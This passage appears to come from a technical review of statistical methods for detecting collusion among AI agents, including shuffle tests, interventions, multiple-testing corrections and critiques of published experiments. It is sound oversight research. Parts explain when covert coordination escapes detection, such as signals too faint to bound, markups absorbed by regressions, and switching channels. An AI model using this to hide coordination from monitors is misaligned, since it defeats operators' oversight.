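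The result of a shuffle test depends on which variable the shuffle holds fixed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models separately labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences for which 100 people had also given labels. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the people disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within three levels of difficulty. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, against 0.060 in the shuffled data, and none of the 10,000 shuffles produced a value close to 0.391. The models had no contact, so it would have been wrong to treat this result as a sign of coordination. A shared tendency to choose the label "contradiction" accounted for about half of the mistakes that all nine made together.

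Jo and colleagues instead inferred the difficulty of each question from the models' own answers. Across 72 models, most of the excess correlation then shrank sharply, and some of it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. But the result depended on which models they included. The correlations fell to the level of noise when they analysed only OpenAI's models, and returned when they added other companies' models, because those could answer some of the questions that were hard for OpenAI's. The method had treated weaknesses shared by a group of similar models as question difficulty.

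### Accounting for too much

The same mistake can hide real coordination. In the running example, suppose that A and B open tickets for each other, and that these tickets make the queue busy. The table would look the same. Independent agents would still share 29.6 minutes given the workload, and the stratified shuffle would still give a p-value of about 0.5. But because the coordination now produces the workload, holding the workload fixed removes the effect that the analyst wants to find.

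A shared medium raises the same difficulty. In Anthropic's simulated market, sellers influenced each other through the public listings board, so comparing prices only among moments when the board looked the same would remove most of the dependence between them. The same applies to a wiki page where agents leave notes.

Conditioning can also make independent agents look dependent. Suppose A and B are independent, each acts in 100 of 1,000 minutes, and they share the expected 10. An analyst with no record of the queue counts a minute as busy if A or B acted in it, which gives 190 busy minutes. If the agents acted independently within those minutes, they would share about 53 (100 × 100/190). They share only 10, so they seem to be avoiding each other. The definition of a busy minute causes this pattern, because if A did not act in a busy minute, B must have.

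Workload measures should come from outside the agents' control, such as customer arrivals, the scheduler's settings or published news. The number of open tickets, total traffic and the size of a shared document are risky because the agents' own actions change them. If only a risky measure is available, the analyst can report the result with and without controlling for it. A link between agents that disappears under the control could come from shared workload or from coordination that changed the workload.

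### Bids that remain correlated after costs

Economists face the same problem with rigged auctions. Competing builders often bid high on the same contracts because those contracts are expensive to carry out. In a 2003 paper on highway repair contracts in the American Midwest, the economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed a test that first accounts for costs:

1. Predict each firm's bids from cost measures, such as the official estimate for the job, the firm's distance from the site and how much of its capacity is already in use.
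2. Subtract the predictions from the actual bids.
3. For each pair of firms that often compete, check whether the remaining differences are correlated.

Firms that bid independently should have uncorrelated remainders once the regression includes the relevant costs. This is a conditional independence test with cost in place of workload, and the calculation is close to Shah and Peters's. It needs a fair number of auctions, since a correlation of 0.25 between two firms' remainders would be significant at the 5 percent level over 100 auctions but not over 50. Bajari and Ye paired this test with another for whether costs affect every firm's bids in the same way. The shuffle of supplier names described earlier relies on a similar assumption, that honest bidders are interchangeable.

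This test can also make both kinds of error. Honest bids may stay correlated because the firms know something the economist doesn't, such as bad ground at the site. A cartel whose members all add 10 percent to their competitive bids could pass the test, because the regression would absorb a constant markup.

AI bidders' bids can also be correlated without coordination because the bidders use similar models. If two suppliers estimate costs with the same model, and it underestimates the price of bridge repairs, both will bid too low on bridges without any contact. A better baseline than zero is the correlation between isolated copies of that model pricing the same jobs. Only a correlation clearly above that baseline would suggest a cause beyond the shared model.

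### Changing what the agents share

Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when the distribution of X given Z is known. An operator who can intervene meets this condition by setting the timing of A's actions with a random procedure, as in Harris's pseudosession method, because the operator then knows that distribution exactly.

**Staggered starts** are the mildest change. If A wakes on the hour and B wakes seven minutes later, their sessions no longer compete for the server, provided the sessions are short. Most of the same-minute dependence goes away, but the agents still share a schedule, so the full 0.286 bits reappear at a lag of seven minutes, where they look like B responding to A. A fixed offset is therefore useful only for ruling out contention.

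**Random delays** rule out a shared schedule as the explanation. Suppose each agent waits a random number of minutes from 0 to 19 after every scheduled wake-up, independently of the other. If only the schedule linked them, each is now equally likely to act in any minute, whatever the other does, and their mutual information falls to zero at every lag. If B is responding to A's posts, its actions will move with A's delays and the dependence will survive. Delays don't remove a common cause that outlasts them, such as a news story that keeps both agents busy for the same three hours. They also have little effect on coordination through the content of messages, which B can read whenever it next wakes.

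**Fresh independent inputs** control for both shared tickets and shared models. If each agent receives its own randomly chosen tasks, two copies of one model will still react alike to similar tasks, but their tasks no longer vary together, so neither do their responses. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) found that independently trained agents seemed to form groups when they received the same inputs, but not when each received its own. Separate inputs don't remove a shared timetable, so the operator should randomise timing as well. Giving agents separate inputs may also remove their reason to coordinate. For example, two suppliers that never bid for the same contract have nothing to divide between them, so finding no coordination in that test is weak evidence of how they behave as rivals.

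**Planted events** test directly for one route of influence. The operator puts something on a channel that only A can see, at random times, and watches B. Suppose the operator picks 40 of 80 hours at random and sends A an unusual ticket in each. If B acts in the ten minutes after the ticket in 18 of those hours, and in the same ten minutes of the hour in 8 of the other 40, an excess that large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. Schedules, news and server load can't explain the excess, because they are unrelated to the random choice of hours. Information about the ticket must have reached B, although it may have leaked through a shared database instead of coming from A. A negative result applies only to the kind of event the operator planted.

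Planting an event with unusual content can help rule out shared habits. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adapts Solomon Asch's experiments on people who went along with a group's wrong answers. It asks a model the same open question many times on its own, then again after showing it answers from other participants. Some of those answers are words the model never gave on its own. If the model then starts using one of them, a shared default is a poor explanation. An operator could do the same by planting an odd price or an invented project name.

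Someone who can only read logs can still use **natural experiments**. Suppose the chat service goes down for a day while tickets keep arriving. If the dependence between A's commits and B's purchases falls sharply that day, after accounting for workload, chat was probably part of the link. If the dependence persists, the two agents' actions may have a common cause, or the agents may have moved to another channel. The comparison is valid only if the outage was unrelated to the workload, and services often fail because they are busy.

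An outage that stops everyone is harder to interpret. In early February 2026, a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and the restart reset every agent's login credentials. Li uses this to check which accounts were running on their own. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, which Li attributes to people having to log their agents back in. But Li also reports that the share of regular accounts rose from 9.2 percent around the time of the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the three days after the restart, and attributes this to heartbeat agents resuming without help. The two figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other. To use an outage as evidence, an analyst has to know what each agent needed to start again.

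An outage can also distort the statistics. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts, divided by their average, is zero. If an outage stretches one of 31 gaps to 44 hours, this ratio rises to 1.3, well inside the range that Li associates with human prompting. Measuring the periods before and after an outage separately avoids this.

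## Testing many agents at once

An operator with 1,000 agents has nearly half a million pairs to test. At a 5 percent threshold, about 25,000 of them would look dependent by chance. Stricter thresholds prevent this but require longer logs.

### How long a log one pair needs

The chi-square statistic for two streams is 2N ln 2 times their estimated mutual information, where N is the number of bins. Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, give its distribution when the streams really are dependent. They state it for transfer entropy, but the same large-sample theory covers mutual information. For two-valued streams, such as "acted" or "did not act", the statistic behaves like the square of a normal variable with standard deviation 1 and mean √λ, where

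λ = 2N ln 2 × I

and I is the true mutual information in bits. At the 5 percent level, this variable has to exceed 1.96. It does so 80 percent of the time if its mean is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, so λ has to be 7.85. Solving for N gives

N ≈ 5.66/I bins.

Detecting the dependence between A and B, at 0.026 bits per minute, requires about 218 minutes of data. A dependence of 0.001 bits per minute requires about 5,700 minutes, or four days. Two agents that each act in a tenth of all minutes have this weaker dependence if they both act in 13.5 of every thousand minutes, instead of the 10 expected by chance. Over four days, they would both act in about 76 minutes instead of 57.

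Weak links quickly become expensive to find. Marinescu (2026), in *Mutual Information second order expansion is the Pearson's chi-square statistic*, shows that the leading term of the estimate is proportional to Pearson's chi-square, which grows with the square of the excess overlap. Halving the excess therefore makes the necessary log about four times as long. (The approximation is good only for weak links. For A and B, Pearson's statistic is 49 and the one based on mutual information is 36.)

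Finer categories also increase the number of bins needed. With ten kinds of action per agent, the test has 81 degrees of freedom and needs about 27/I bins, nearly five times as many. Finer categories are worth the extra data only if they reveal much more dependence, as when messages are recorded as "up" or "down" instead of only as activity.

These figures also apply to shuffle tests. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) indicates that a permutation test has about the same power as one based on the theoretical distribution.

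### What bursts add

The rule assumes independent bins. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, use a classical formula for the number of independent observations that a correlated record is worth. For a long log it is approximately

N / (1 + 2 Σ r_A(u) r_B(u)),

where r_A(u) is the correlation between A's stream and the same stream u minutes earlier, and the sum runs over all positive lags. For ten-minute bursts that can start at any time, this correlation falls in a nearly straight line from 1 to 0 over ten minutes. The sum is then about 2.85 and the divisor 6.7. A dependence of 0.001 bits per minute now takes 26 days to detect instead of four. If both agents' bursts start only on ten-minute marks, as in the earlier example, the divisor is 10 and the wait is 39 days.

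If only one agent acts in bursts, the products in the sum are zero and the effective sample size equals the length of the log. If one acts in bursts and the other tends to pause after each action, the products are negative. The effective sample size is then larger than the length of the log, and an uncorrected test will miss real links.

Ignoring bursts usually causes the opposite error, false positives. On brain-imaging data, Cliff and colleagues found that the standard chi-square test for mutual information, set to a 5 percent false-positive rate, gave false positives in over 80 percent of cases.

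### Half a million pairs

A group of 1,000 agents has 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. If each agent uses three channels, every pair of agents has nine pairs of streams. Testing each pair of streams at 11 lags, from five minutes before to five minutes after in one-minute steps, requires about 49 million tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of one or more false positives, called the family-wise error rate, at or below 5 percent. For 499,500 pairs, the threshold is 0.05/499,500, or about 1 in 10 million. This is about 500,000 times stricter than 0.05, but the log only needs to be about five times as long, which is 19 days for a dependence of 0.001 bits.

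The number of shuffles grows much faster than the number of pairs. To reach a p-value of 1 in 10 million, each pair needs about 10 million shuffles, so 500,000 pairs need 5 trillion. A computer that performs a million shuffles a second would take nearly two months. An exact formula can replace the shuffles only if the bins are independent.

Some of the surrogates that handle bursts can't reach such a threshold. Circular shifts give only one surrogate per minute of log, so reaching a p-value of 1 in 10 million would take 19 years of data. Swapping trials requires at least 11 comparable runs (11! is about 40 million), and a permute-match test requires at least eight (8⁸ is about 17 million).

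An operator who can tolerate a few false alarms can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are false positives. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, finds the largest m such that at least m of the M p-values are at or below 0.05m/M, and flags the pairs with those p-values. The threshold is more lenient when more pairs have small p-values.

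The gain is small when coordination is rare. The table shows how much log data is needed to detect 80 percent of linked pairs, assuming each linked pair has 0.001 bits of mutual information per minute and the bins are independent.

| Tests | Correction | Threshold per test | Length of log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pair | None | 0.05 | 4 days |
| 499,500 pairs, 1,000 linked | Benjamini–Hochberg | 8 in 100,000 | 11 days |
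| 499,500 pairs, 10 linked | Benjamini–Hochberg | 8 in 10 million | 17 days |
| 499,500 pairs | Bonferroni | 1 in 10 million | 19 days |
| 49 million stream pairs and lags | Bonferroni | 1 in 1 billion | 24 days |

The procedure's guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. P-values from pairs that share an agent may be neither. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024) note in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values* that analysts usually can't check this condition and just assume it.

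They also contribute a method that needs fewer shuffles. In its simplest form, it shuffles a pair until ten surrogates have matched or exceeded the real score, then drops the pair. It can also stop early when the result is strong. After t shuffles, of which L reached the real score, the p-value is 10/(t + 10 − L), which assumes that the next 10 − L shuffles would all reach it too. If this value is below the threshold, the analyst can flag the pair and stop shuffling.

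In simulations with 1,000 tests, this method took about 200 shuffles per test on average and had almost the same power as 10,000 shuffles for every test. Using a fixed 200 shuffles per test had considerably less power. For 499,500 pairs of which ten are linked, each unlinked pair would take about 150 shuffles on average and each linked pair about 12 million. The total would be about 200 million shuffles instead of 5 trillion, which would cut the running time from two months to a few minutes.

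### When few pairs collude

Suppose ten of the 499,500 pairs collude, and the test has a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a power of 90 percent. It flags 9 of the 10 colluding pairs and about 4,995 of the other 499,490. Only 9 of the roughly 5,000 alarms, or 0.18 percent, are true.

More statistical power would hardly help, since a perfect detection rate would add only one true alarm. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 55,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about systems that look for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance.

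Testing the flagged pairs again on a fresh log removes most of the chance results. About 50 false alarms and 8 true ones remain after a second test at the same settings. After a third, the operator can expect 7 true alarms and less than one false alarm, which is a short enough list for people to review.

Pairs of agents that share a workload will still be flagged after retesting or under a stricter threshold, because their dependence is real and will appear in every log. If a common schedule or queue links 1 percent of pairs, the operator has about 5,000 alarms that no correction for multiple testing can reduce. Accounting for workload within each test therefore matters more than the choice of correction.

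The pattern of alarms also carries information. Ten colluding pairs might be a ring of five agents, since five agents form exactly ten pairs. A test with 90 percent power would flag about nine of those ten. If false alarms fell on pairs independently at a rate of 1 percent, the expected number of five-agent groups with at least nine flagged pairs would be only about 0.00008, even though there are 8 trillion such groups. A cluster like this would stand out among the 5,000 alarms. (Agents that serve the same queue would form clusters too.)

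### Testing the network as a whole

One way to use this structure is to test each agent against all the others together. Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, do this in stages:

1. For each target agent, find the other agent whose past most improves the prediction of the target's next action.
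2. Compare this improvement with the largest one found in each shuffled copy of the data. If it is significant, add that agent to the list and look for the next.
3. Drop agents from the list that no longer contribute once the others are known.
4. Test the whole list together, and correct the resulting p-values for the number of targets.

Comparing the largest real value with the largest shuffled values accounts for the search over many candidates. This is slightly less strict than Bonferroni, and at significance level α it needs only a little more than 1/α shuffles of each candidate, however many candidates there are. With 1,000 agents, the last step involves 1,000 tests instead of one for each of the 499,500 pairs. However, a fairly strong link can go unreported if the target's list as a whole is not significant.

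On simulated networks of up to 100 nodes, with an average of three incoming links per node, precision (the share of reported links that were real) averaged above 98 percent. Recall (the share of real links that were found) was also above 98 percent with 10,000 time steps but fell in shorter records. The simulations had no hidden common causes, but an operator of real agents can't assume there are none.

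The Quadratic Assignment Procedure (QAP) tests whether dependence between agents follows a known pattern, such as which agents can message each other. The analyst puts the mutual information of every pair into a table with one row and one column per agent, and records in a second table which pairs have an open message channel. The analyst measures the correlation between the two tables, then randomly reassigns the agents' names in one of them, moving rows and columns together, and measures the correlation again. The reassignment and measurement are repeated many times.

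The shuffle has to apply the same reordering to rows and columns because entries that share an agent are related. For example, a very active agent may have high scores with everyone. As *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) explains, the reshuffled table keeps the network's entire structure and loses only its link to the other table.

Because the procedure pools evidence, it can detect links far too weak for pairwise tests. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents share a chat room, and each of their 1,225 pairs has 0.0002 bits of mutual information per minute. After four days, a pairwise test with a Bonferroni correction would most likely flag none of them. But the average chi-square statistic would be about 2.6 among these pairs and 1 among the rest, a gap of nearly 40 standard errors. The operator would learn that the chat room's members are dependent as a group, but not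 which pairs are responsible.

Agents in one chat room probably share tasks too, so the analyst should include a table of shared workload as a control. Researchers who study animals have the same problem, since two animals may meet often only because their ranges overlap. *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* recommends a shuffling method called double semi-partialling. Applied here, it predicts the table of open message channels from the table of shared workload, then shuffles only what the prediction leaves unexplained.

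*Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (Dekker and Krause, 2026) extends this to counts, such as the number of messages or rapid replies between two agents. When Dekker and Krause compared their statistics with a bell curve instead of reshuffled tables, false-positive rates reached up to 96 percent at a nominal 5 percent. When they reshuffled and also modelled how much each agent sends and receives overall, the rates stayed between 3.5 and 7 percent. Modelling those tendencies also raised the power to detect a modest effect from at most 32 percent to at least 99.9 percent.

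*Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) points out that QAP tests aren't guaranteed to hold their false-positive rate in small samples when the analyst controls for other variables in a general regression. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* used a simpler test that shuffled agents' names across individual wiki edits. It notes that this test accounts for less of the network's structure than QAP and has limited power with 606 agents.

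### What pairwise tests miss

Three streams can be dependent even if every pair of them is independent. Suppose A and B each act at random in half of all minutes, and C acts only when exactly one of them does, a rule called exclusive-or.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | Idle |
| Idle | Acts | Acts |
| Acts | Idle | Acts |
| Acts | Acts | Idle |

The four rows are equally likely. C acts half the time whether A acts or is idle, so A alone gives no information about C. The same is true of B, and A and B are independent by construction. All three pairwise mutual informations are therefore zero, but A and B together determine C, so I(A,B;C) is 1 bit.

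Synergy is information that several sources provide only in combination. Riedl, who measured it in experiments on groups of language models, splits the information two sources give about a target into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what either source alone would provide (redundancy), and synergy. In the exclusive-or example, the whole bit is synergy. If C instead copied A, and B always did the same as A, the whole bit would be redundancy.

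A simple measure of synergy subtracts the separate contributions from the joint one:

I(A,B;C) − I(A;C) − I(B;C).

This gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit for exclusive-or and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit for the copies, so a group with both synergy and redundancy can score zero or below. One of Riedl's measures has the same weakness. It compares how well the group's total predicts its own future with the sum of how well each agent predicts that future. It can detect combinations of any size with one calculation per group, but redundancy can hide them.

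Changing how often A and B act can easily break the perfect cancellation. If each acts in only 10 percent of minutes and C follows the same rule, C acts in 90 percent of the minutes when A acts and 10 percent of the others. A and C then share 0.21 bits that a pairwise test could detect, eight times as much as A and B share in the running example. Novelli and colleagues similarly argue that purely synergistic links are unlikely in noisy systems. Their stagewise search depends on such links being unlikely, because in the original exclusive-or case neither A nor B alone improves the prediction of C, and the search would stop before trying them together.

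There are 166 million groups of three among 1,000 agents and 41 billion groups of four, so searching them all takes a lot of computation. With on–off streams and a Bonferroni correction, detecting 0.001 bits of purely three-way dependence takes about 26 days of independent bins, only a week more than for pairs. With more categories, the main problem is getting enough data. If each agent has ten kinds of action, a table for three agents has 1,000 cells, and the upward bias in I(A,B;C) is 11 times as large as the bias for a pair. Riedl limited the bias partly by looking at no more than three agents at a time.

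A sensible compromise for most operators is to test every pair of agents, and to look for three-way dependence only within small groups that have a reason to coordinate, such as the bidders in one auction.

### The limit on detecting faint signals

No statistical method can reliably detect coordination that produces almost the same records as ordinary behaviour. Ghanem applies a standard bound to covert signalling between agents:

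detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(ε/2).

Here ε is the relative entropy between the distributions of ordinary and coordinated records, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of a record's probabilities under the two. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

The proof treats any test as a list of the possible records it flags. The test's false-positive rate is the probability that ordinary behaviour produces a record on the list, and its detection rate is the probability that coordinated behaviour does. The gap between these rates can't exceed the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same list, which is at most √(ε/2) by Pinsker's inequality. If ε is 0.005 nats, this limit is 5 percentage points, so a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate detects at most 6 percent of coordinated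 cases.

The bound depends on the whole record tested, so more data can raise it. If two agents behave normally except that their streams are dependent, ε is their total mutual information over the record. At 0.001 bits per minute, a test at the 5 percent level can detect at most 11 percent of such pairs from ten minutes of data and 64 percent from 1,000 minutes. The chi-square test detects about 22 percent from 1,000 minutes, well below the bound.

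Missing data lowers the cap on the gap between the two rates. If the operator sees a random quarter of the messages, and each message contributes independently to ε, the cap is half as large.

An operator who finds nothing should therefore report the weakest dependence the test could have detected. With one day of independent one-minute bins and 80 percent power, that is about 0.004 bits per minute for a single pair chosen in advance. It rises to 0.019 bits for 499,500 pairs with a Bonferroni correction, not far below the 0.026 bits between A and B.

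## Controlled experiments with known answers

In an experiment, the researcher decides in advance whether two agents are in contact, which an operator who gets a positive result in a live deployment rarely finds out. Papadopoulos and Psannis could therefore test the shuffles on learners that never interacted and on others that copied an action at a set rate. Most other experiments use games, where agents share so much that a common signal can easily be mistaken for coordination.

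### Colluding and cooperating players

The test builds directly on Bonjour and colleagues' work on mutual information between players' actions. In most competitive games, players may not share information, so an observer has only their moves as evidence. Bonjour and colleagues report that the measure detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock paper scissors, where everyone moves at once, and also worked in poker, where players act in turn and hold hidden cards.

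Rock paper scissors is an easy case because a careful honest player chooses at random, so honest players should have no mutual information. Suppose two players secretly agree on the same random move in a share c of the rounds and choose independently in the rest. Their mutual information is then

I = [(1 + 2c)/3] log₂(1 + 2c) + [2(1 − c)/3] log₂(1 − c) bits per round.

If the agents collude in half of the rounds, the mutual information is 0.33 bits, and about 26 rounds are enough to detect the collusion 80 percent of the time at the 5 percent significance level. If they collude in a tenth of the rounds, the mutual information is only 0.014 bits, and detection takes about 600 rounds.

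Players who learn from earlier rounds are harder to judge, because everyone sees the same history. If a third player favours rock for a while and then paper, two honest opponents will both learn to play paper and later scissors. Over the whole record their moves will be dependent, although each is only reacting to the third player. In poker, the rules create dependence even between honest players, because a player who faces a raise folds more often. The right baseline for a suspicious pair is the mutual information between honest players in the same seats, which a plain shuffle of the hands doesn't provide.

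Researchers had earlier used the measure on people who were supposed to cooperate. In *Mutual Information as a Measure of Coordination in Collaborative Interaction*, Trendafilov, Maye and colleagues (2015) had pairs of players tilt a board to guide a ball through a maze, with each player controlling one axis. They recorded the force in the players' fingers, coded whether it switched at each moment, and found 0.42 bits of mutual information between the two players, out of a possible 1 bit. They then replaced one player's record with an artificial wave of similar frequency. The mutual information between the remaining player and the wave was still 0.27 bits, even though the wave could not respond to the player.

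Most of the 0.42 bits could therefore come from the two signals rising and falling at similar rates. A single artificial wave also gives no spread of values, so it can't yield a p-value. Trendafilov and colleagues rightly define their measure as mutual information given the state of the shared environment, but they left out the ball's position when they calculated it. Both players were watching the same ball, which may account for some of the remaining 0.15 bits.

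### Ten guessers who never meet

The most extensive experiment with language-model agents is Riedl's game, described earlier, in which ten agents try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. The agents are copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and each guesses a whole number from 0 to 50. They can't communicate, don't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they all get the same feedback, which is only that the total was "too high" or "too low".

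That shared feedback is enough to correlate their guesses. Suppose the target is 123 and every agent searches by halving the remaining range. All ten guess 25, then 12, 18, 15 and 13, then alternate between 12 and 13, with totals of 120 and 130. The mutual information between any two agents is as high as their streams allow, but each would have made the same guesses if it had received the same feedback from a recording. To win, the agents have to guess different numbers, for example with seven guessing 12 and three guessing 13.

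The feedback also passes a little information between the agents. One agent's higher guess can move the total from "too low" to "too high" and so change what the other nine do next. A positive result in this game could therefore reflect a common input, mutual influence through the total, or both.

Riedl ran the game 600 times, 200 times under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the game's instructions. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The "theory of mind" prompt added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement it.

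Riedl's first criterion is the synergy with which two agents' current guesses predict the pair's next guesses. The group's score is the median over its 45 pairs. The second criterion, S, is positive when the group's error, V (the total minus the target), predicts its own next value better than the ten separate predictions added together:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σₖ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),

where X_{k,t} is agent k's guess in round t, measured from an equal share of the target.

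The nulls came from two shuffles. One of them, the row shuffle, exchanges guesses among the agents within each round. It leaves every round's total unchanged, so I(V_t; V_{t+1}) is the same in every surrogate, and only the terms for individual agents can change. The row shuffle therefore tests whether it matters which agent made which guess.

The column shuffle, which Riedl used for the main results, rearranges the rounds in blocks of two. The main text describes it as disrupting the alignment between agents while preserving each agent's own dynamics, but the appendix describes moving all the agents' guesses together. If the guesses move together, agents that matched each other in a round still match in every surrogate, and the shuffle instead destroys the order of the rounds. A group that only reacts to feedback would then tend to score above the null, because its next guesses depend on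 its last ones.

Overall, 32 percent of groups passed the first criterion. The share was 37 percent with the plain prompt, 44 percent with personas and 18 percent with the theory of mind prompt. Groups whose agents were not told to think about one another therefore passed about twice as often as groups whose agents were, which makes it hard to read the criterion as a measure of deliberate coordination.

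Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, and the results for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that repeated failure to coordinate can also produce synergy. Groups of these agents solved the game in only 5.5 to 14 percent of runs, mostly because they got stuck overshooting and undershooting. Yet 10.5 percent of the groups passed the first criterion, and the combined result across groups was highly significant.

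### Too few small p-values

On the second criterion, only about 3.5 percent of the 600 groups, or 21, had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 or so expected by chance. A shortfall of that size would happen about one time in 20. Yet when Riedl combined all the p-values with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Fisher's method sums −2 ln p over the groups. If no group has a real effect and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each group contributes 2 on average, so the sum for 600 groups should be about 1,200. A combined p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires a sum of about 1,650. The 21 small p-values can't account for the difference. Even if all 21 were 1/201, the lowest value that 200 shuffles allow, and the rest were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the sum would be about 1,198 and the combined p-value about 0.5.

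Riedl's summary figures suggest that many groups had p-values that were fairly low but not below 0.05. On the data without any trend removed, more than three quarters of the groups scored above the median of their own surrogates. If 87 percent of groups had p-values below 0.5, spread evenly apart from the shortage below 0.05, the combined p-value would fall just below 10⁻¹⁶. Weak effects in most groups could produce such a pattern, but they would normally also increase the number of p-values below 0.05. Short games may partly explain why they did not. A game that ends after six rounds has three two-round blocks, which have only six possible orders, so its p-value can't be lower than 0.17.

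Another possibility is that some p-values equaled zero, as they can under the uncorrected formula r/M. With 200 shuffles, this would happen by chance in about three of 600 groups. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single zero makes the combined p-value zero, regardless of the p-values in the other 599 groups. Riedl's appendix reports combined p-values of 0 for a variant of the first criterion, though these could be very small numbers rounded to 0.

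The results from the other four models count against this second explanation. Their combined p-values on the same criterion were 1.000, 0.015, 0.662 and 0.00024, and none of these could occur if the sum had included an uncorrected zero. With 300 groups per model and 200 shuffles per group, at least one of the four sums would very likely have included a zero, but with 1,000 shuffles it is plausible that none did. A histogram of the 600 p-values would show which explanation is right.

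Even if the first explanation is correct, the combined result wouldn't show that most groups were coordinating, because Fisher's method only tests whether all the groups fit the null hypothesis. If the shuffle destroys a rhythm that comes from the feedback, nearly every group will score slightly above its null, and pooling hundreds of groups will turn that slight excess into a very small p-value.

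### A baseline of agents that only follow feedback

Riedl addressed this problem by building an artificial agent that only searches by halving. Ten such agents solve the game only when the target is divisible by ten. Their guesses show what shared feedback produces by itself, so Riedl subtracted them from the real guesses and tested what remained.

Changing the baseline reversed the result. The table gives the p-values for the first criterion, with guesses sorted into three bins, after removing either a linear time trend or the behaviour of the artificial agents.

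| Prompt | Linear trend removed | Feedback-following removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Theory of mind | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The plain and persona groups passed easily with the linear trend removed, while the theory of mind groups failed. Only the theory of mind groups passed with the stricter baseline. Riedl concludes that only these groups had structure beyond shared trends and agents following feedback independently, and attributes their failure on the simpler baseline to sparse data and a wide null distribution.

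The stricter baseline is the better comparison because shared feedback is the obvious rival explanation and a straight line can't represent oscillation. But a p-value of 0.025 is modest support, and a Bonferroni correction for the three prompts would raise it to 0.075. A different measure, how well three agents together predict the group's next error, gives stronger evidence that the prompt changed something. With the time trend removed, this measure was clearly above its null for the theory of mind groups (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) and indistinguishable from it for the other two.

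Those agents still never saw one another. They were all told to imagine what others would do, and they all adjusted to the same signal. The prompt also did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups won. The experiment's artificial group is useful for monitoring deployed agents. An operator who knows which public signals the agents follow can simulate agents that respond only to those signals and use the simulated agents' scores as the baseline.

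### Agreement without contact

Berg and colleagues built a test case that was certain to contain no coalition. They divided twelve agents, each a small neural network, into three groups of four and gave each group a fixed, randomly generated rule that used eight input numbers to select one of four actions. They trained each agent separately to copy its group's rule. The agents exchanged no messages and shared no parameters, and no agent's training depended on what another did. Given the same input, agents in the same group still chose the same action 98.4 percent of the time.

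The detection method reads internal states, the numbers inside each network between its input and its output. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the mutual information between the internal states of every pair of agents.
2. Treat the agents as points in a network, with the mutual information as the strength of each link.
3. Find a division into two sets that cuts through as little of the total link strength as possible, while penalising lopsided divisions.

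When each agent received its own random inputs, the method correctly found no coalition. The average mutual information within the two sets was only 1.01 times the average between them, and the division didn't isolate any of the three groups. When all agents received the same inputs, the three groups appeared in the mutual information again. Two standard clustering methods that looked only at which agents chose the same actions also found all three groups, which Berg and colleagues count as false positives.

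The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that internal states can distinguish real coupling from similar behaviour, because the comparison changed two things at once. The clustering methods used actions under shared inputs, while the successful method used internal states under separate inputs. Each network's internal state and actions depend only on its own input, so if the inputs are independent, the internal states and actions must be too. With separate inputs, a test on the agents' actions would have given the same correct answer. So would a test on agents that had trained as partners, because nothing passed between the agents during the measurement.

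The matching positive experiment has the opposite problem. Berg and colleagues rewarded twelve agents for choosing the same action as the rest of their group, and gave an extra reward for matching one particular partner. The method's first division kept every group intact in four of five runs, and the method recovered all six pairs in all five. However, agents in the same group received the same target as part of their input, partners shared a second target, and different groups had independent targets. These agents didn't exchange messages either, so the shared targets account for all the mutual information between their internal states. Even untrained networks given these inputs would show some dependence.

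A weak link could also be hard to see in the ratio of 1.01, because estimation bias pulls the ratio towards 1. Berg and colleagues sorted internal activity into eight bins and used 150 episodes for each estimate. By the bias formula given earlier, the estimated mutual information between two unrelated streams could average up to about 0.24 bits under those conditions. Adding the same background to every pair brings the ratio closer to 1. A shuffled null would have shown how far from 1 the ratio has to be to distinguish it from chance.

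In a second set of experiments, Berg and colleagues applied the method to a single language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it read sentences about four people named Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. The method recovered the described teams in all five repetitions. When the stated teams conflicted with descriptions of who worked together, it recovered the stated teams. These results show how a model represents a description of a group, not whether several agents are coordinating. Berg and colleagues recommend the method for screening, not as a standalone detector of collusion.

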